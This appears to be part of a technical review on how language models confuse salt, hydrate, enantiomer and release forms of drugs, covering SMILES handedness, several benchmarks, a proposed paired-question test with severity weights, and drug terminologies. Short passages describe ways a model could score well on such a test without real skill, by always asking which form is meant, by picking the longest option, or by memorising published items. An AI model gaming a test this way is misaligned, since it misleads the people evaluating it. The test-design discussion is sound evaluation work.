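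ChemIDBench gives only indirect evidence about salts and hydrates, and can't show whether a model distinguishes metoprolol succinate from the tartrate, because Saadi and Wang removed these forms from the data. Their filter excluded names containing words such as "succinate", "tartrate", "hydrochloride" and "dihydrate", as well as any SMILES string with a separate counter-ion. The results do show that a model can answer differently when given two correct identifiers for the same molecule, so a model that learned a fact under "Toprol-XL" may not recall it when asked about "metoprolol succinate".

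Correcting a fact under a drug's common name may not correct it when the drug is written as SMILES. Saadi and Wang used two standard editing methods to change a drug's stated use under its common name, then asked about the same drug by SMILES. In six of eight combinations of model and method, the change didn't reliably carry over. They had more success training a small add-on for each molecule, which taught the model to respond to the SMILES as it would with the name present. With these add-ons, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B recalled an average of 0.87 facts per molecule from SMILES, up from 0.05.

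### Why handedness is hard to learn from SMILES

In SMILES, the handedness sign at an atom is either @ or @@. Looking from the neighbour written first, @ means that the other neighbours run anticlockwise in the order written, and @@ means that they run clockwise. The symbol therefore has no fixed meaning of its own. Writing the same molecule in a different order can change it, as these strings for metoprolol show:

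| SMILES | Molecule |
| --- | --- |
| `CC(C)NC[C@H](O)COc1ccc(CCOC)cc1` | S-metoprolol |
| `CC(C)NC[C@@H](COc1ccc(CCOC)cc1)O` | S-metoprolol |
| `CC(C)NC[C@@H](O)COc1ccc(CCOC)cc1` | R-metoprolol |

The last two strings both contain @@ but describe opposite enantiomers. To tell them apart, a model has to combine the symbol with the order in which the string lists the groups around the chiral atom. To label the enantiomer R or S, it must also rank those groups, and the ranking can depend on atoms far away in the string.

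Models sometimes take a shortcut when identifying stereocentres. In an example from *MolecularIQ* (2026), a model asked to list the R centres in a molecule relied on the @ and @@ symbols without ranking the groups, and found four of the five centres.

#### A sudden improvement during training

*Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures from string* (2023) found that @ and @@ could stall training for a long time in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *From Syntax to Semantics* (2026), Li, Yoshikai and colleagues studied how a model eventually gets past this stall. They trained three versions of a model to convert randomly ordered SMILES strings into a standard order. Reordering can swap @ and @@, so the model can't succeed by copying the symbol.

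The models soon learned most other symbols, but accuracy on @ and @@, which mark handedness, stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 for more than 30,000 training steps. A model would score roughly that if it put these symbols in the right places but chose between them at random. Accuracy then rose abruptly. On one set of molecules, the share of whole strings that the model converted correctly jumped from about 0.5 to 0.9.

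The symbols / and \\, which describe the arrangement around a double bond, did not cause this delay. The correct choice between them depends only on the bonds next to the double bond, while the correct choice between @ and @@ can depend on the whole molecule.

Li and colleagues traced most of the change to the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. They combined parts of the model saved before and after the jump, then tested the combinations on strings with handedness symbols. The early version got 45 percent right. Replacing its output stage with a later one raised this to 49 percent, while replacing its encoder instead raised it to 67 percent. In the fully trained model, switching off three small components of the encoder cut accuracy on such strings from 99.97 to 81.55 percent, while switching off three random ones made almost no difference.

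So a model can learn to handle @ and @@ almost perfectly, given enough suitable training. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model applies a chemist's rules. Their model only converts strings, and it splits SMILES into individual symbols, whereas a chatbot's tokens may combine @ with other characters. Li and colleagues add that developers deliberately train many chemical models on SMILES with the stereochemistry removed, so those models cannot learn it.

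#### Training that removes the difference

Training can make a model worse at separating enantiomers. In *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, Sieben and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether embeddings of SMILES strings preserve small changes in a molecule. They made 1,000 pairs of original and altered molecules for each of ten changes, including the inversion of a chiral center. They then checked whether a separate program could tell the originals from the altered versions using only the embeddings.

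The trained models' embeddings preserved most of the other changes but not the inverted atom. An untrained model with random settings did preserve it, because swapping @ for @@ changes the input and nothing had taught the model to ignore that change. Sieben and Zimmermann attribute the loss to training goals that don't depend on handedness. For example, some of their models learned to predict calculated properties, most of which are the same for both enantiomers.

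The untrained model hadn't learned any chemistry. These embeddings also change when the same molecule is written as a different SMILES string, so they can cause false splits as well as false merges. A database that searches by learned embeddings could therefore return R-citalopram for a query about escitalopram, even though their SMILES strings differ. A conventional *molecular fingerprint*, which records the groups around each atom according to fixed rules, avoided both problems in this test.

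Sieben and Zimmermann tested a small model, with 41 million parameters, that takes only SMILES strings as input. Their result may not apply to large chatbots, but it could apply to the specialised search tools that chatbots use.

### Writing the answer

A model that has identified the right tablet can still shorten its name. "Take your metoprolol once a day" sounds natural and may be correct for the patient. The short name becomes a problem when someone copies "metoprolol 50 mg" from the answer into a medication list. No study cited above measures how often this happens.

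The output format can also make a model lose the form. If a program expects only a drug, a dose and a frequency, the model may have nowhere to put "succinate" or "ER". Adding fields for them helps only if the model fills them in correctly. In the leaflet study, every answer had the required format, but some left out warnings, and during early testing the model invented doses for certain age groups.

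### Whether larger models avoid these errors

The models tested in ChemIDBench are far weaker than the best current ones, so their scores don't indicate the error rates of today's best models. Among the tested models, scale alone didn't help much. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, scored highest on questions about a drug's use when given the drug's name, but got only 0.9 percent right when given its SMILES.

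Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) reported similar results earlier in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*. They asked models to predict a reaction's product from either SMILES or systematic names. General models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview gave matching answers at most 1 percent of the time, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Models built for reasoning were more accurate but not correspondingly more consistent. Yan and colleagues also trained four sizes of GPT-2 on matched pairs of names and SMILES, and the larger versions did no better. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and training on more examples did help.

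Some results from recent models are more encouraging. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) gave models the three-dimensional coordinates of molecules without any SMILES. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 and the smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 0.27. A model that reasons well about coordinates might also work out handedness step by step, though this test doesn't show that it can. However, the best model in *ChemInsight* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 27.8 percent for breadth of chemical knowledge and reasoning, though newer models have since replaced it.

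Larger models will probably make fewer errors in the reasoning step, such as misidentifying Monomil XL or misreading an @ symbol. They can also use lookup tools and chemistry software, so they less often need to recall codes or work out handedness from text. Neither improvement restores a word that an earlier step deleted. If normalization has turned the order into "metoprolol 50 mg once daily", a strong model might infer the extended-release tablet from the schedule. That guess would often be right, but the same line could also come from a mistaken order for the tartrate, and the guess would then hide the mistake. To find out which tablet the doctor ordered, the model would need the original text or an answer from somebody who has seen the bottle.

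## Testing whether models keep the forms apart

Several published tests measure part of this problem. One has models name a drug's formulations, three deal with the handedness of molecules, and two have models choose or review prescriptions. None sets two forms of one substance side by side and counts how often a model confuses them.

### Listing a drug's formulations

The most direct measurement is of an older model, GPT-4o. In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked it to list every US formulation of each of 290 drugs and compared the lists with a commercial drug reference (*Large language models management of medications*). Its lists were complete and correct for 138 drugs, or 47.6 percent (the abstract says 49 percent). On average, it left out 1.23 formulations per drug and invented 1.14.

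A "formulation" here means a dosage form in a particular strength, so an invented entry may be a real type of tablet in a strength that nobody sells. GPT-4o made 0.79 errors per drug for drugs with fewer than five formulations and 6.08 for drugs with more than ten. A longer list gives more chances for error, but drugs with many formulations are also the ones whose forms people most need to tell apart.

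The per-drug averages are less certain than the count of perfect lists. Henry and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly named 1,369 of 2,088 real formulations, which would leave 719 missing, but they count only 358 as missing and don't explain the difference.

The requested format covered the release form but not the salt. For metoprolol, "50 mg tablet" and "50 mg extended release tablet" would both count as right, whether or not the model could identify the first as the tartrate and the second as the succinate.

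In a second experiment, GPT-4o received the names of 38 drugs and wrote an order for each, which two pharmacists graded. Six orders contained a drug error, and two of those six involved the release form:

- "Bupropion 150 mg" by mouth twice a day. The graders read this as the immediate-release tablet, which doesn't come in 150 mg and should be taken three or four times a day. The order would have been right for the sustained-release tablet.
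- "Diltiazem 60 mg" by mouth twice a day. Immediate-release diltiazem should be taken four times a day, while the 12-hour extended-release form fits the order.

In both cases GPT-4o may have recalled the schedule of the slow-release product and dropped the suffix from its name, or it may have attached the wrong schedule to the ordinary tablet. Neither a reader of the test results nor a pharmacist who received such an order could tell from the order alone which had happened.

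### Handedness in descriptions and drawings

*MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that models make when they describe a molecule from its SMILES string. Five models wrote the descriptions, and chemists marked 1,193 errors across 525 molecules. Of the errors, 111 (9.3 percent) were stereochemical, such as a wrong R or S label.

That figure is a share of all errors, not the rate at which models get handedness wrong. The marking rules probably also lower it. For most kinds of statement, the chemists checked for a counting error first, then a numbering error and then a stereochemical one, and they recorded a phrase with two errors under the earlier category. Under one branch of the rules, a description that never mentions stereochemistry also passes, although other branches can count the omission as an error. The omission is serious for the confusions discussed here, because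 a description of escitalopram that leaves out its handedness fits citalopram equally well.

Wu and colleagues then asked a range of models to find and repair the errors in the flawed descriptions. Grok-3 was best at naming the types of error present, with an F1 of 66.6 out of 100. The models were much worse at repair, and no system got more than 12.5 percent of the corrections right, as judged by another model. These scores cover all six error types together, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

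*MolecularIQ* has tasks on R and S centres, on the arrangement around double bonds and on whether the stereochemistry is specified. Software computes every correct answer from the structure. Most questions that ask for a count are paired with one that asks which atoms the model counted, which helps reveal when the model reached the right total by luck. But every molecule in the test is a single fragment. A salt or hydrate normally counts as two or more, so the test almost certainly leaves them out.

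#### Building 300 molecules in three dimensions

Most recently, in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models drawings of 300 molecules and asked for the position of every atom in space. Each model could view the drawing, write and run code, look at the structure it built from different angles and relax it with a physics program, but had no internet access. A separate program then checked the atoms, bonds, handedness and arrangement around any metal.

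GPT-6 Astra built 255 of 300 molecules correctly (85 percent). Nine of its 45 failures were stereochemical, and 21 involved the arrangement around a metal or similar centre.

The raw number of stereochemical failures understates the problem for weaker models, because the program rejects a structure with the wrong atoms or bonds before checking its handedness. The last column of this table therefore divides stereochemical failures by the number of structures with the right atoms and bonds.

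| Model | Built correctly | Stereochemical failures | Right atoms and bonds | Stereochemical failure rate among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 255 | 9 | 285 | 3.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 242 | 14 | 280 | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 195 | 8 | 242 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 191 | 13 | 249 | 5.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 180 | 26 | 238 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 157 | 26 | 210 | 12.4% |
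| Qwen3.8-Max | 150 | 9 | 182 | 4.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 143 | 13 | 176 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 79 | 18 | 115 | 15.7% |

GPT-6 Luna has twice as many stereochemical failures as GPT-6 Astra, but its failure rate is five times as high. Claude Opus 5 nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on handedness despite building 60 fewer molecules correctly. The comparison is rough because a different set of molecules reached the handedness check for each model, and some molecules have no handedness.

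Some failures were the kind of error that changes a drug. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both built the mirror image of morphine, with all five stereocentres inverted. The drawing shows morphine in perspective, and GPT-6.1 Sol took its wedge-shaped bonds literally. It had written a SMILES string for the correct enantiomer earlier in the same session, but it never compared the two. With malayamycin A, a natural product, GPT-6.1 Sol missed two bold bonds that fix the handedness of two atoms. It generated all four possible arrangements and kept the one with the lowest calculated energy, but energy doesn't indicate which stereoisomer a chemist drew, and the model got the handedness of one atom wrong.

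The test doesn't measure how models handle salts, because Xu and colleagues erased any counter-ion that appeared in a drawing but not in the reference structure. The models also worked from drawings, not names, so a high score doesn't show that a model would distinguish escitalopram from citalopram in a list of medicines.

### Prescription benchmarks

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 questions built from real hospital records. Each gives a patient's history and a list of options, and the model must pick every medicine that the doctors ordered at that moment. Each option gives a medicine, a dose and a route, such as metoprolol tartrate, 25 mg, by mouth. GPT-5 picked exactly the right set most often, on 48.7 percent of questions. (The abstract gives the best result as 46.1 percent, which is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.) GPT-4o did so on 21.7 percent. That gap is a good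 reason not to treat the GPT-4o results on formulations as describing today's models.

The score does not depend on the salt or the release form. An option includes the salt if the hospital record did, but the salt is rarely needed to answer the question. A language model wrote the wrong options. It was told to choose medicines that would be wrong for the patient and to enter only the drug name, as in the example "Metoprolol". No suggested strategy was to offer the right drug in the wrong form. The instructions also exclude any moment when a medicine's name appears twice, which would remove some cases where a patient received two forms of a drug together. The route distinguishes an injection from a tablet, but not the two metoprolol tablets, which are both taken by mouth.

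The prescription-review benchmark in *HUMAN-LEVEL AND BEYOND* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this. It draws 2,259 questions from training textbooks for clinical pharmacists and sorts prescription errors into 14 types. One type is an inappropriate dosage form or route, such as a solid tablet for a patient who has trouble swallowing, but there is no type for salts.

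A mix-up between release forms could fit several of the 14 error types. If a doctor orders a once-daily tablet twice a day, a reviewer could call it a wrong dosage form, a wrong dosing regimen or an ambiguous prescription. The choice affects the score because a short answer that gives the wrong type gets zero, even if the model described the problem correctly. Yang and colleagues report overall scores but no separate result for release forms.

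Twenty-seven pharmacists also answered 100 of the questions, and any test of drug forms should include a similar comparison. On the short-answer part, the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.431 out of 1, while the three most senior pharmacists averaged 0.322. Since the pharmacists also scored low, the model's low score may be due as much to the questions or the marking as to the model itself.

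None of the work described here is a public test devoted to salts, hydrates or release forms, though one may exist. Building one doesn't require new chemistry, since the answers can be taken from existing labels, molar masses and drug schedules.

### Six minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two test questions that are identical except for the form qualifier. Each question goes in a separate conversation so that the contrast between them doesn't give the model a hint. In the table, the words in brackets are the two versions.

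| Difference | Question | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salt | A protocol calls for 600 mg of chloroquine (base / phosphate). How many milligrams of chloroquine phosphate is that? | 1,000 mg | 600 mg |
| Hydrate | How many grams of copper(II) sulfate (anhydrous / pentahydrate) make 250 mL of a 0.100 M solution? | 3.99 g | 6.24 g |
| Enantiomer | What is the highest daily dose of (citalopram / escitalopram) on the US label for most adults? | 40 mg | 20 mg |
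| Release form | A patient takes 300 mg of bupropion (SR / XL) a day. How is this usually divided? | 150 mg twice a day | 300 mg once a day |
| Carrier | Is 5 mg/kg a day of amphotericin B (liposomal / deoxycholate) within the dose limits for an adult? | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Is (levomethorphan / dextromethorphan) in a US federal drug schedule? | Yes, Schedule II | No |

The answer key needs a country, a date and a source for each question, because labels and schedules change. It also needs a tolerance. For example, 600 mg of chloroquine base is equivalent to 1,000 mg of chloroquine phosphate by the rounded figure on US labels, or 968 mg by molar mass. Both answers are reasonable, and neither could be mistaken for 600 mg, the answer a model would give if it confused the salt with the base.

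The bupropion pair compares SR with XL, because comparing the ordinary tablet with XL would miss a model that confuses the two slow-release forms.

### Pairs where the answer should not change

A model could do well on those six pairs by assuming that every change of qualifier changes the answer. Control pairs catch this. They look the same but have one answer for both versions:

| Difference | Question | Answer to both |
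| --- | --- | --- |
| Salt | Can a patient who is allergic to metoprolol itself take metoprolol (succinate / tartrate)? | No |
| Hydrate | How many moles of copper ions are in 0.0250 mol of copper(II) sulfate (anhydrous / pentahydrate)? | 0.0250 |
| Enantiomer | Can a pregnant woman safely take (R- / S-) thalidomide for nausea? | No |
| Release form | Can fluoxetine raise metoprolol levels in a patient who takes (Lopressor / Toprol-XL)? | Yes |
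| Carrier | Is 5 mg/kg a day of liposomal amphotericin B from (one supplier / another supplier) within the dose limits for an adult? | Yes |
| Legal status | Is (levomoramide / dextromoramide) in US Schedule I? | Yes |

An experiment by Henry and colleagues shows how much a test can miss without such questions. They gave GPT-4o lists of medicines and asked whether any two of them interact. When the model could search the web, its average score rose from 54.7 to 69.2 percent. But on the 24 lists with no interaction, its median score fell from 100 to 40 percent because it began reporting interactions that weren't there. A test in which every list contained an interaction would have missed this decline.

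Some controls can swap two names for the same drug. In *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave three OpenAI models the same clinical case twice, once with a cancer drug's brand name and once with its generic name, and compared the answers. This method suits a test of drug forms, but someone has to check each swap by hand. "Toprol-XL" is more specific than "metoprolol", so a model that answers differently for the two may be right.

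### When the model should ask

A third version of each question leaves the qualifier out. Sometimes the right response is then to ask which form the user means:

- "How many grams of copper sulfate do I need for 250 mL of a 0.100 M solution?"
- "The order says metoprolol 300 mg, to be given now as one dose. Should I give it?"
- "The doctor wants 300 mg of colistin a day. How many milligrams of powder is that?"

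For the copper sulfate question, a model could also give both masses and say which solid each is for. This should earn full marks because it is as safe as asking and quicker for the user. A model that controls a dispensing robot needs stricter marking because it has to choose one mass to weigh out.

Other questions don't need to specify the form. The answer to "Can fluoxetine raise metoprolol levels?" is the same for every salt and tablet, so a model that asks which salt the patient takes wastes the user's time. Without questions like this in the test, a model could get full marks by always asking which form is meant.

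### Keeping the wording from giving the answer away

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly because drug names vary so much in free text. But listing both "metoprolol succinate" and "metoprolol tartrate" as options cues the model to distinguish the salts, and the format can't show whether the model would have left out the salt when writing the name itself. At least part of the test should therefore use free-text answers.

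If a test has to be multiple choice, the right and wrong options should be equally detailed. If the right answers come from hospital records and include salt names, but a language model writes the wrong ones and leaves salt names out, the model being tested could score well by picking the longest name.

A program that marks free-text answers needs to extract the parent name, the qualifier, the number and the unit separately and compare each one. Henry and colleagues used several measures of text similarity alongside the pharmacists' grading. One such measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. "Metoprolol succinate 50 mg" and "metoprolol tartrate 50 mg" share three words of four, so the wrong salt scores 0.75 out of 1. Wu and colleagues show that descriptions of molecules can score highly on measures of this kind and still contain many chemical errors. A program that first maps each answer to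 an ingredient, as RxMap does, would find no difference between the two metoprolol answers.

Errors can also depend on where information appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found 137 cases in which a Gemini model chose a medicine that the patient's record listed as an allergy. When they repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the error disappeared in 117 of them. Those errors came from a missed line in a long record rather than a lack of knowledge. A form qualifier such as "XL" is shorter than an allergy list and may be easier to miss, so a test should include some prompts in which the qualifier appears only once, several pages before the question.

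Models may also memorize a published test. *MolecularIQ* addresses this with a version that generates fresh questions from new molecules. The same approach works for any question that involves arithmetic. For example, a program can vary the volume and concentration in the copper sulfate question and recompute both answers. It can't vary the legal questions much, because they depend on a few facts.

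### Counting merges and splits

The marker should score pairs as well as single questions. If a model answers "yes" to both amphotericin questions, it gets half of them right, yet it has learned nothing about the difference. Four rates cover most of what a user of the test would want to know:

- **False merge rate:** the share of pairs with different answers for which the model gives the same answer twice.
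- **False split rate:** the share of control pairs for which it gives two different answers.
- **Pair accuracy:** the share of all pairs for which both answers are right.
- **Asking errors:** the share of questions on which it should have asked but guessed, and separately the share on which it asked for no reason.

A model may also give each form the other's answer. The marker should record this swap separately from a merge, because the model has still told the forms apart. The marker should also allow for guessing, since on a yes-or-no pair a model that answers at random gets both right a quarter of the time and gives two different answers half the time.

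Consistency across a pair is useful only alongside accuracy. In one of their tasks, Gallifant and colleagues asked three models which of four drugs interacts with a given one. The models did not do better with brand names than with generic names to a statistically significant degree, but every model scored below 26 percent, and guessing would give 25.

A test also needs to ask each question more than once. Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each list of medicines five times, and it gave differing answers for 33 of the 83 lists. A model that treats two forms as the same in one run out of five would often pass a test that asked only once.

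### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

A 10 percent error in a trazodone dose and a fivefold error with amphotericin are both one wrong answer. A severity weight can separate them by comparing the size of the error with the room for error that the drug allows. One simple version is:

**severity = |ln(dose received / correct dose)| / ln(safety margin)**

The safety margin is the factor by which the dose can be off before serious harm becomes likely. A severity of 0 means the dose was right, and 1 means it was off by the full margin. With the logarithm, doubling and halving the dose count as errors of equal size, but a drug may need different margins for overdoses and underdoses.

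In the following examples, the amphotericin margin is Fungizone's absolute limit (1.5 mg/kg) divided by its usual upper dose (1 mg/kg). The other margins are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Error | Dose received / correct dose | Safety margin | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trazodone base in place of the same mass of hydrochloride | 1.10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Escitalopram at the citalopram dose | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
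| Chloroquine phosphate in place of the same mass of base | 0.60 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Tacrolimus at twice the intended dose | 2 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| Fungizone at 5 mg/kg, a liposomal dose | 5 | 1.5 | 3.97 |

The escitalopram and tacrolimus errors both double the dose, but the tacrolimus error gets almost three times the weight because tacrolimus has a narrower therapeutic margin.

The formula doesn't cover errors that have no dose ratio, such as a wrong legal status or an amide coupling that fails because the amine was still a hydrochloride. Pharmacists, chemists or lawyers would have to set the weights for these errors by hand, and they should do so before anyone runs the test, so that nobody can adjust the weights to favour a particular model.

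#### A model with 98 percent accuracy and one dangerous answer

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A makes two errors, the small trazodone error and the Fungizone error. Model B makes ten, each as small as the trazodone error and with the same margin.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Total severity | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Most severe error | 3.97 | 0.09 |
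| Errors with a severity above 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model A is clearly more accurate, at 98 percent, but the total severity of its errors is nearly five times as high. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy would get the model that approves a potentially fatal infusion.

In the total, about 47 trazodone-sized errors count as much as one Fungizone error, although none of the 47 would harm a patient in the same way. The result also depends on the assumed margins. With a trazodone margin of 1.5, Model B's total rises to 2.3, still below Model A's. With a margin of 1.2, which would be implausibly narrow for this drug, Model B's total is higher than Model A's. A report on such a test should therefore give the total and list every error with a severity above 1.

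Severe errors are also the hardest to measure, because a good model makes few of them. If a model makes no severe errors on 100 independent questions, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions with no severe errors. There aren't 3,000 drugs with a confusion as dangerous as amphotericin's, so a test builder would have to reuse the same few dozen pairs of forms in many different patient records and orders. Those questions wouldn't be fully independent, so the true rate would be less certain than with 3,000 independent questions.

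## What level of identity a drug terminology should keep

A developer can make a language model's answers safer by *grounding* each drug it mentions, which means linking the mention to an entry in a maintained terminology. Software can then look up the dose or interactions under that entry instead of relying on the model's memory. But a general entry leaves out differences that a more specific one records. RxNorm has one entry for metoprolol and another for the 50 mg Toprol-XL tablet, and both are correct for a patient who takes that tablet. If the system stores only the metoprolol entry, software can't later determine from its code which salt or release form the patient has.

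A terminology's level of identity, or *identity granularity*, is how small a difference is enough for it to give two things separate entries. Models often choose entries at the wrong level. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents using systematized nomenclature of medicine*, tested four models on Thai clinic documents. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an F1 of 73.3 percent for finding medical terms and 44.7 percent for also linking them to the right SNOMED CT entry. Some of the wrong entries were slightly broader or narrower than the right one, and a more lenient score that took the hierarchy into account was 54.6 percent.

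Only 8 percent of the terms were medicines, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't give an error rate for drug names. In one recorded error, a model marked "Amlodipine 5mg" where the human annotators had marked only the substance, amlodipine. The model's version would have been more useful for a dosing system.

### RxNorm's levels, from ingredient to brand

The National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 5* lists 19 types of RxNorm entry. Five of them are enough to follow a tablet from its active moiety to its brand:

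| Level | What it specifies | Toprol-XL 50 mg | Celexa 20 mg | Lexapro 10 mg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredient | Usually the active moiety | metoprolol | citalopram | escitalopram |
| Precise ingredient | A particular form, mostly a salt or isomer | metoprolol succinate | citalopram hydrobromide | escitalopram oxalate |
| Clinical drug component | Ingredient and strength | metoprolol succinate 50 mg | citalopram 20 mg | escitalopram 10 mg |
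| Clinical drug | Ingredient, strength and dose form | 24-hour metoprolol succinate 50 mg extended-release oral tablet | citalopram 20 mg oral tablet | escitalopram 10 mg oral tablet |
| Branded drug | The clinical drug and its brand | the same, with [Toprol] | the same, with [Celexa] | the same, with [Lexapro] |

At RxNorm's ingredient level, metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate share the number 6918, which NDCList's *Metoprolol* lists with no salt or release form. NDCList's *Citalopram 20 mg Oral Tablet* gives citalopram's number as 2556, while escitalopram has its own ingredient number, 321988, according to AutoICD API's *RxNorm · IN · 321988*. The ingredient level therefore combines these two salts but lists escitalopram, an enantiomer of citalopram, separately. Some other enantiomers aren't separate at this level, because RxNorm also classifies some isomers as precise ingredients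 under a broader parent.

#### Where the salt comes back

A drug's name doesn't always include the salt, even at a more specific level of the terminology. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview*, the full name of a clinical drug uses the basis of strength, the substance whose mass is given in milligrams. The metoprolol tablet's name therefore includes "succinate", while the escitalopram tablet's name leaves out "oxalate". The escitalopram entry links to the oxalate in a separate field, but a program that reads only names would miss it.

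Some alternative names in an entry are risky to use in calculations. The title of NDCList's page *Escitalopram oxalate 10 mg Oral Tablet* is the name intended for prescribing screens. Read literally, this name describes a tablet with 10 mg of the oxalate, or 7.8 mg of escitalopram. The real tablet contains 10 mg of escitalopram, which is about 12.8 mg of the oxalate.

NDCList's metoprolol entry gives two conflicting strengths. One field lists 50 mg "expressed as metoprolol succinate", but a synonym lists 47.5 mg of the succinate, equivalent to 50 mg of the tartrate, which agrees with the FDA label. The entry's SNOMED CT name is "Metoprolol tartrate (as metoprolol succinate) 50 mg prolonged-release oral tablet". The 50 mg is correct for the tartrate, but a text search for "metoprolol tartrate" would return a succinate tablet. A synonym in NDCList's *Toprol XL 50 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral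 Tablet* gives a third figure, 49.5 mg, which is probably a typing error.

These discrepancies are about 5 percent or less for metoprolol, too small to harm most patients. But they show that a model can find the right entry and still take a wrong fact from one of its names.

#### Where the release form comes back

Of the five levels, only the clinical drug and the branded drug include the release form, and even entries at these levels can be too general. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Technical Documentation* describes extended-release entries with a duration, such as "24 HR", and entries without one. An entry without a duration can link to several that have one. A system that used "bupropion hydrochloride 150 mg extended-release oral tablet" would merge the 12-hour SR tablet with the 24-hour XL tablet.

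The library acknowledges that its usual combination of ingredient, strength and dose form sometimes groups drugs that need separate codes in practice. Users noticed such problems in electronic prescribing systems and in drug formularies, which list the medicines an insurer or hospital covers. The library handles these cases by adding a term to the start of the name. The entry for Zyban, a brand of bupropion for people who want to stop smoking, begins "Smoking Cessation 12 HR Bupropion Hydrochloride 150 MG". Wellbutrin SR has the same salt, strength and duration but treats depression.

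In 2008 the library merged syrups and elixirs into "oral solution" because the distinction was causing mismatches between package codes. Elixirs usually contain alcohol, so a patient who has to avoid alcohol can't rely on the merged entry alone.

RxNorm also leaves out bulk powders and dietary supplements, so a chemist's bottle of copper sulfate, or the sodium bromide that the man with bromism bought online, needs a different kind of identifier.

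### What other systems keep

The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), which the WHO maintains, groups active ingredients by what they treat. The dictionary of medicines and devices (dm+d) is the NHS's catalogue of products. FDA's Unique Ingredient Identifier (UNII) is a code for a substance, which FDA assigns from its molecular structure or a description. The table shows what each system usually keeps:

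| System | Salt | Hydrate | Enantiomer | Release form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATC | Rarely | No | Usually | No |
| SNOMED CT | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, in product entries |
| dm+d | Yes, often in a separate field | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, in product entries |
| UNII | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| InChIKey, full | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the structure specifies it | No |
| InChIKey, first block | Yes | Yes | No | No |

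The dm+d entry for citalopram tablets is a good model for a database. In NHSBSA's *Virtual Medicinal Product (VMP)*, the product name is "Citalopram 20mg tablets", the ingredient field lists citalopram hydrobromide, and another field records that the 20 mg refers to citalopram. A prescriber sees a short name, and a program can still find the salt and the basis of strength.

SNOMED CT has a separate substance entry for escitalopram oxalate, linked to another substance by "is modification of", as OHDSI's *Escitalopram oxalate* shows. SNOMED CT's full tablet names also describe ordinary tablets as "conventional release". This avoids the ambiguity of brand-name suffixes, where a missing XL could mean that the tablet is ordinary or that the writer forgot the suffix.

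ATC usually ignores salts but can divide one ingredient by use, so it isn't simply a coarser version of the other terminologies. *Aioli* (Parry, Pera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finasteride, which has one code for low doses against baldness and another for high doses against an enlarged prostate. A record that lists only "finasteride" therefore can't be mapped to a single ATC code, although it matches one RxNorm ingredient.

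UNII is the most thorough of the systems for substances. FDA's *ESCITALOPRAM* and *ESCITALOPRAM OXALATE* have different codes, and FDA label data for citalopram list separate codes for the hydrobromide and its active moiety. But a UNII can't distinguish bupropion SR from bupropion XL, since both tablets contain the same substance.

Information about hydrates is easily lost when data moves between systems. Katsch, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Semiautomatic mapping of a national drug terminology to standardised OMOP drug concepts*, matched Austria's list of medicines to RxNorm and its extension for drugs sold outside the United States. In one example, the mapping went from "Zinksulfat-Heptahydrat" to the correct registry number for the heptahydrate, then to the RxNorm ingredient "zinc sulfate". The heptahydrate is 23 percent zinc by mass, and the anhydrous salt is 40 percent. The match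 is fine for finding patients who took zinc, but not for calculating how much zinc they took.

### The two blocks of an InChIKey

Some databases match compounds by the first block of the InChIKey, the 14 letters that depend on which atoms connect to which. These are the first two blocks for citalopram and its relatives (the key for the oxalate is listed by PharmaCompass):

| Substance | First block | Second block |
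| --- | --- | --- |
| Citalopram | `WSEQXVZVJXJVFP` | `UHFFFAOYSA` |
| Escitalopram | `WSEQXVZVJXJVFP` | `FQEVSTJZSA` |
| Escitalopram oxalate | `KTGRHKOEFSJQNS` | `BDQAORGHSA` |

Matching on the first block of the InChIKey merges escitalopram with citalopram, which needs twice the dose, and separates escitalopram from escitalopram oxalate, the salt in Lexapro tablets. RxNorm's ingredient level does the opposite, keeping escitalopram separate from citalopram and grouping it with its oxalate.

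The salt gets a different first block because the software computes the block from every atom in the drawing, including the oxalate's. Water molecules change the block in the same way. The key is a *hash*, a short code that software can compute from a structure but can't turn back into one. A program therefore can't remove the oxalate from the key and has to return to the structure, remove the counter-ion and compute a new key.

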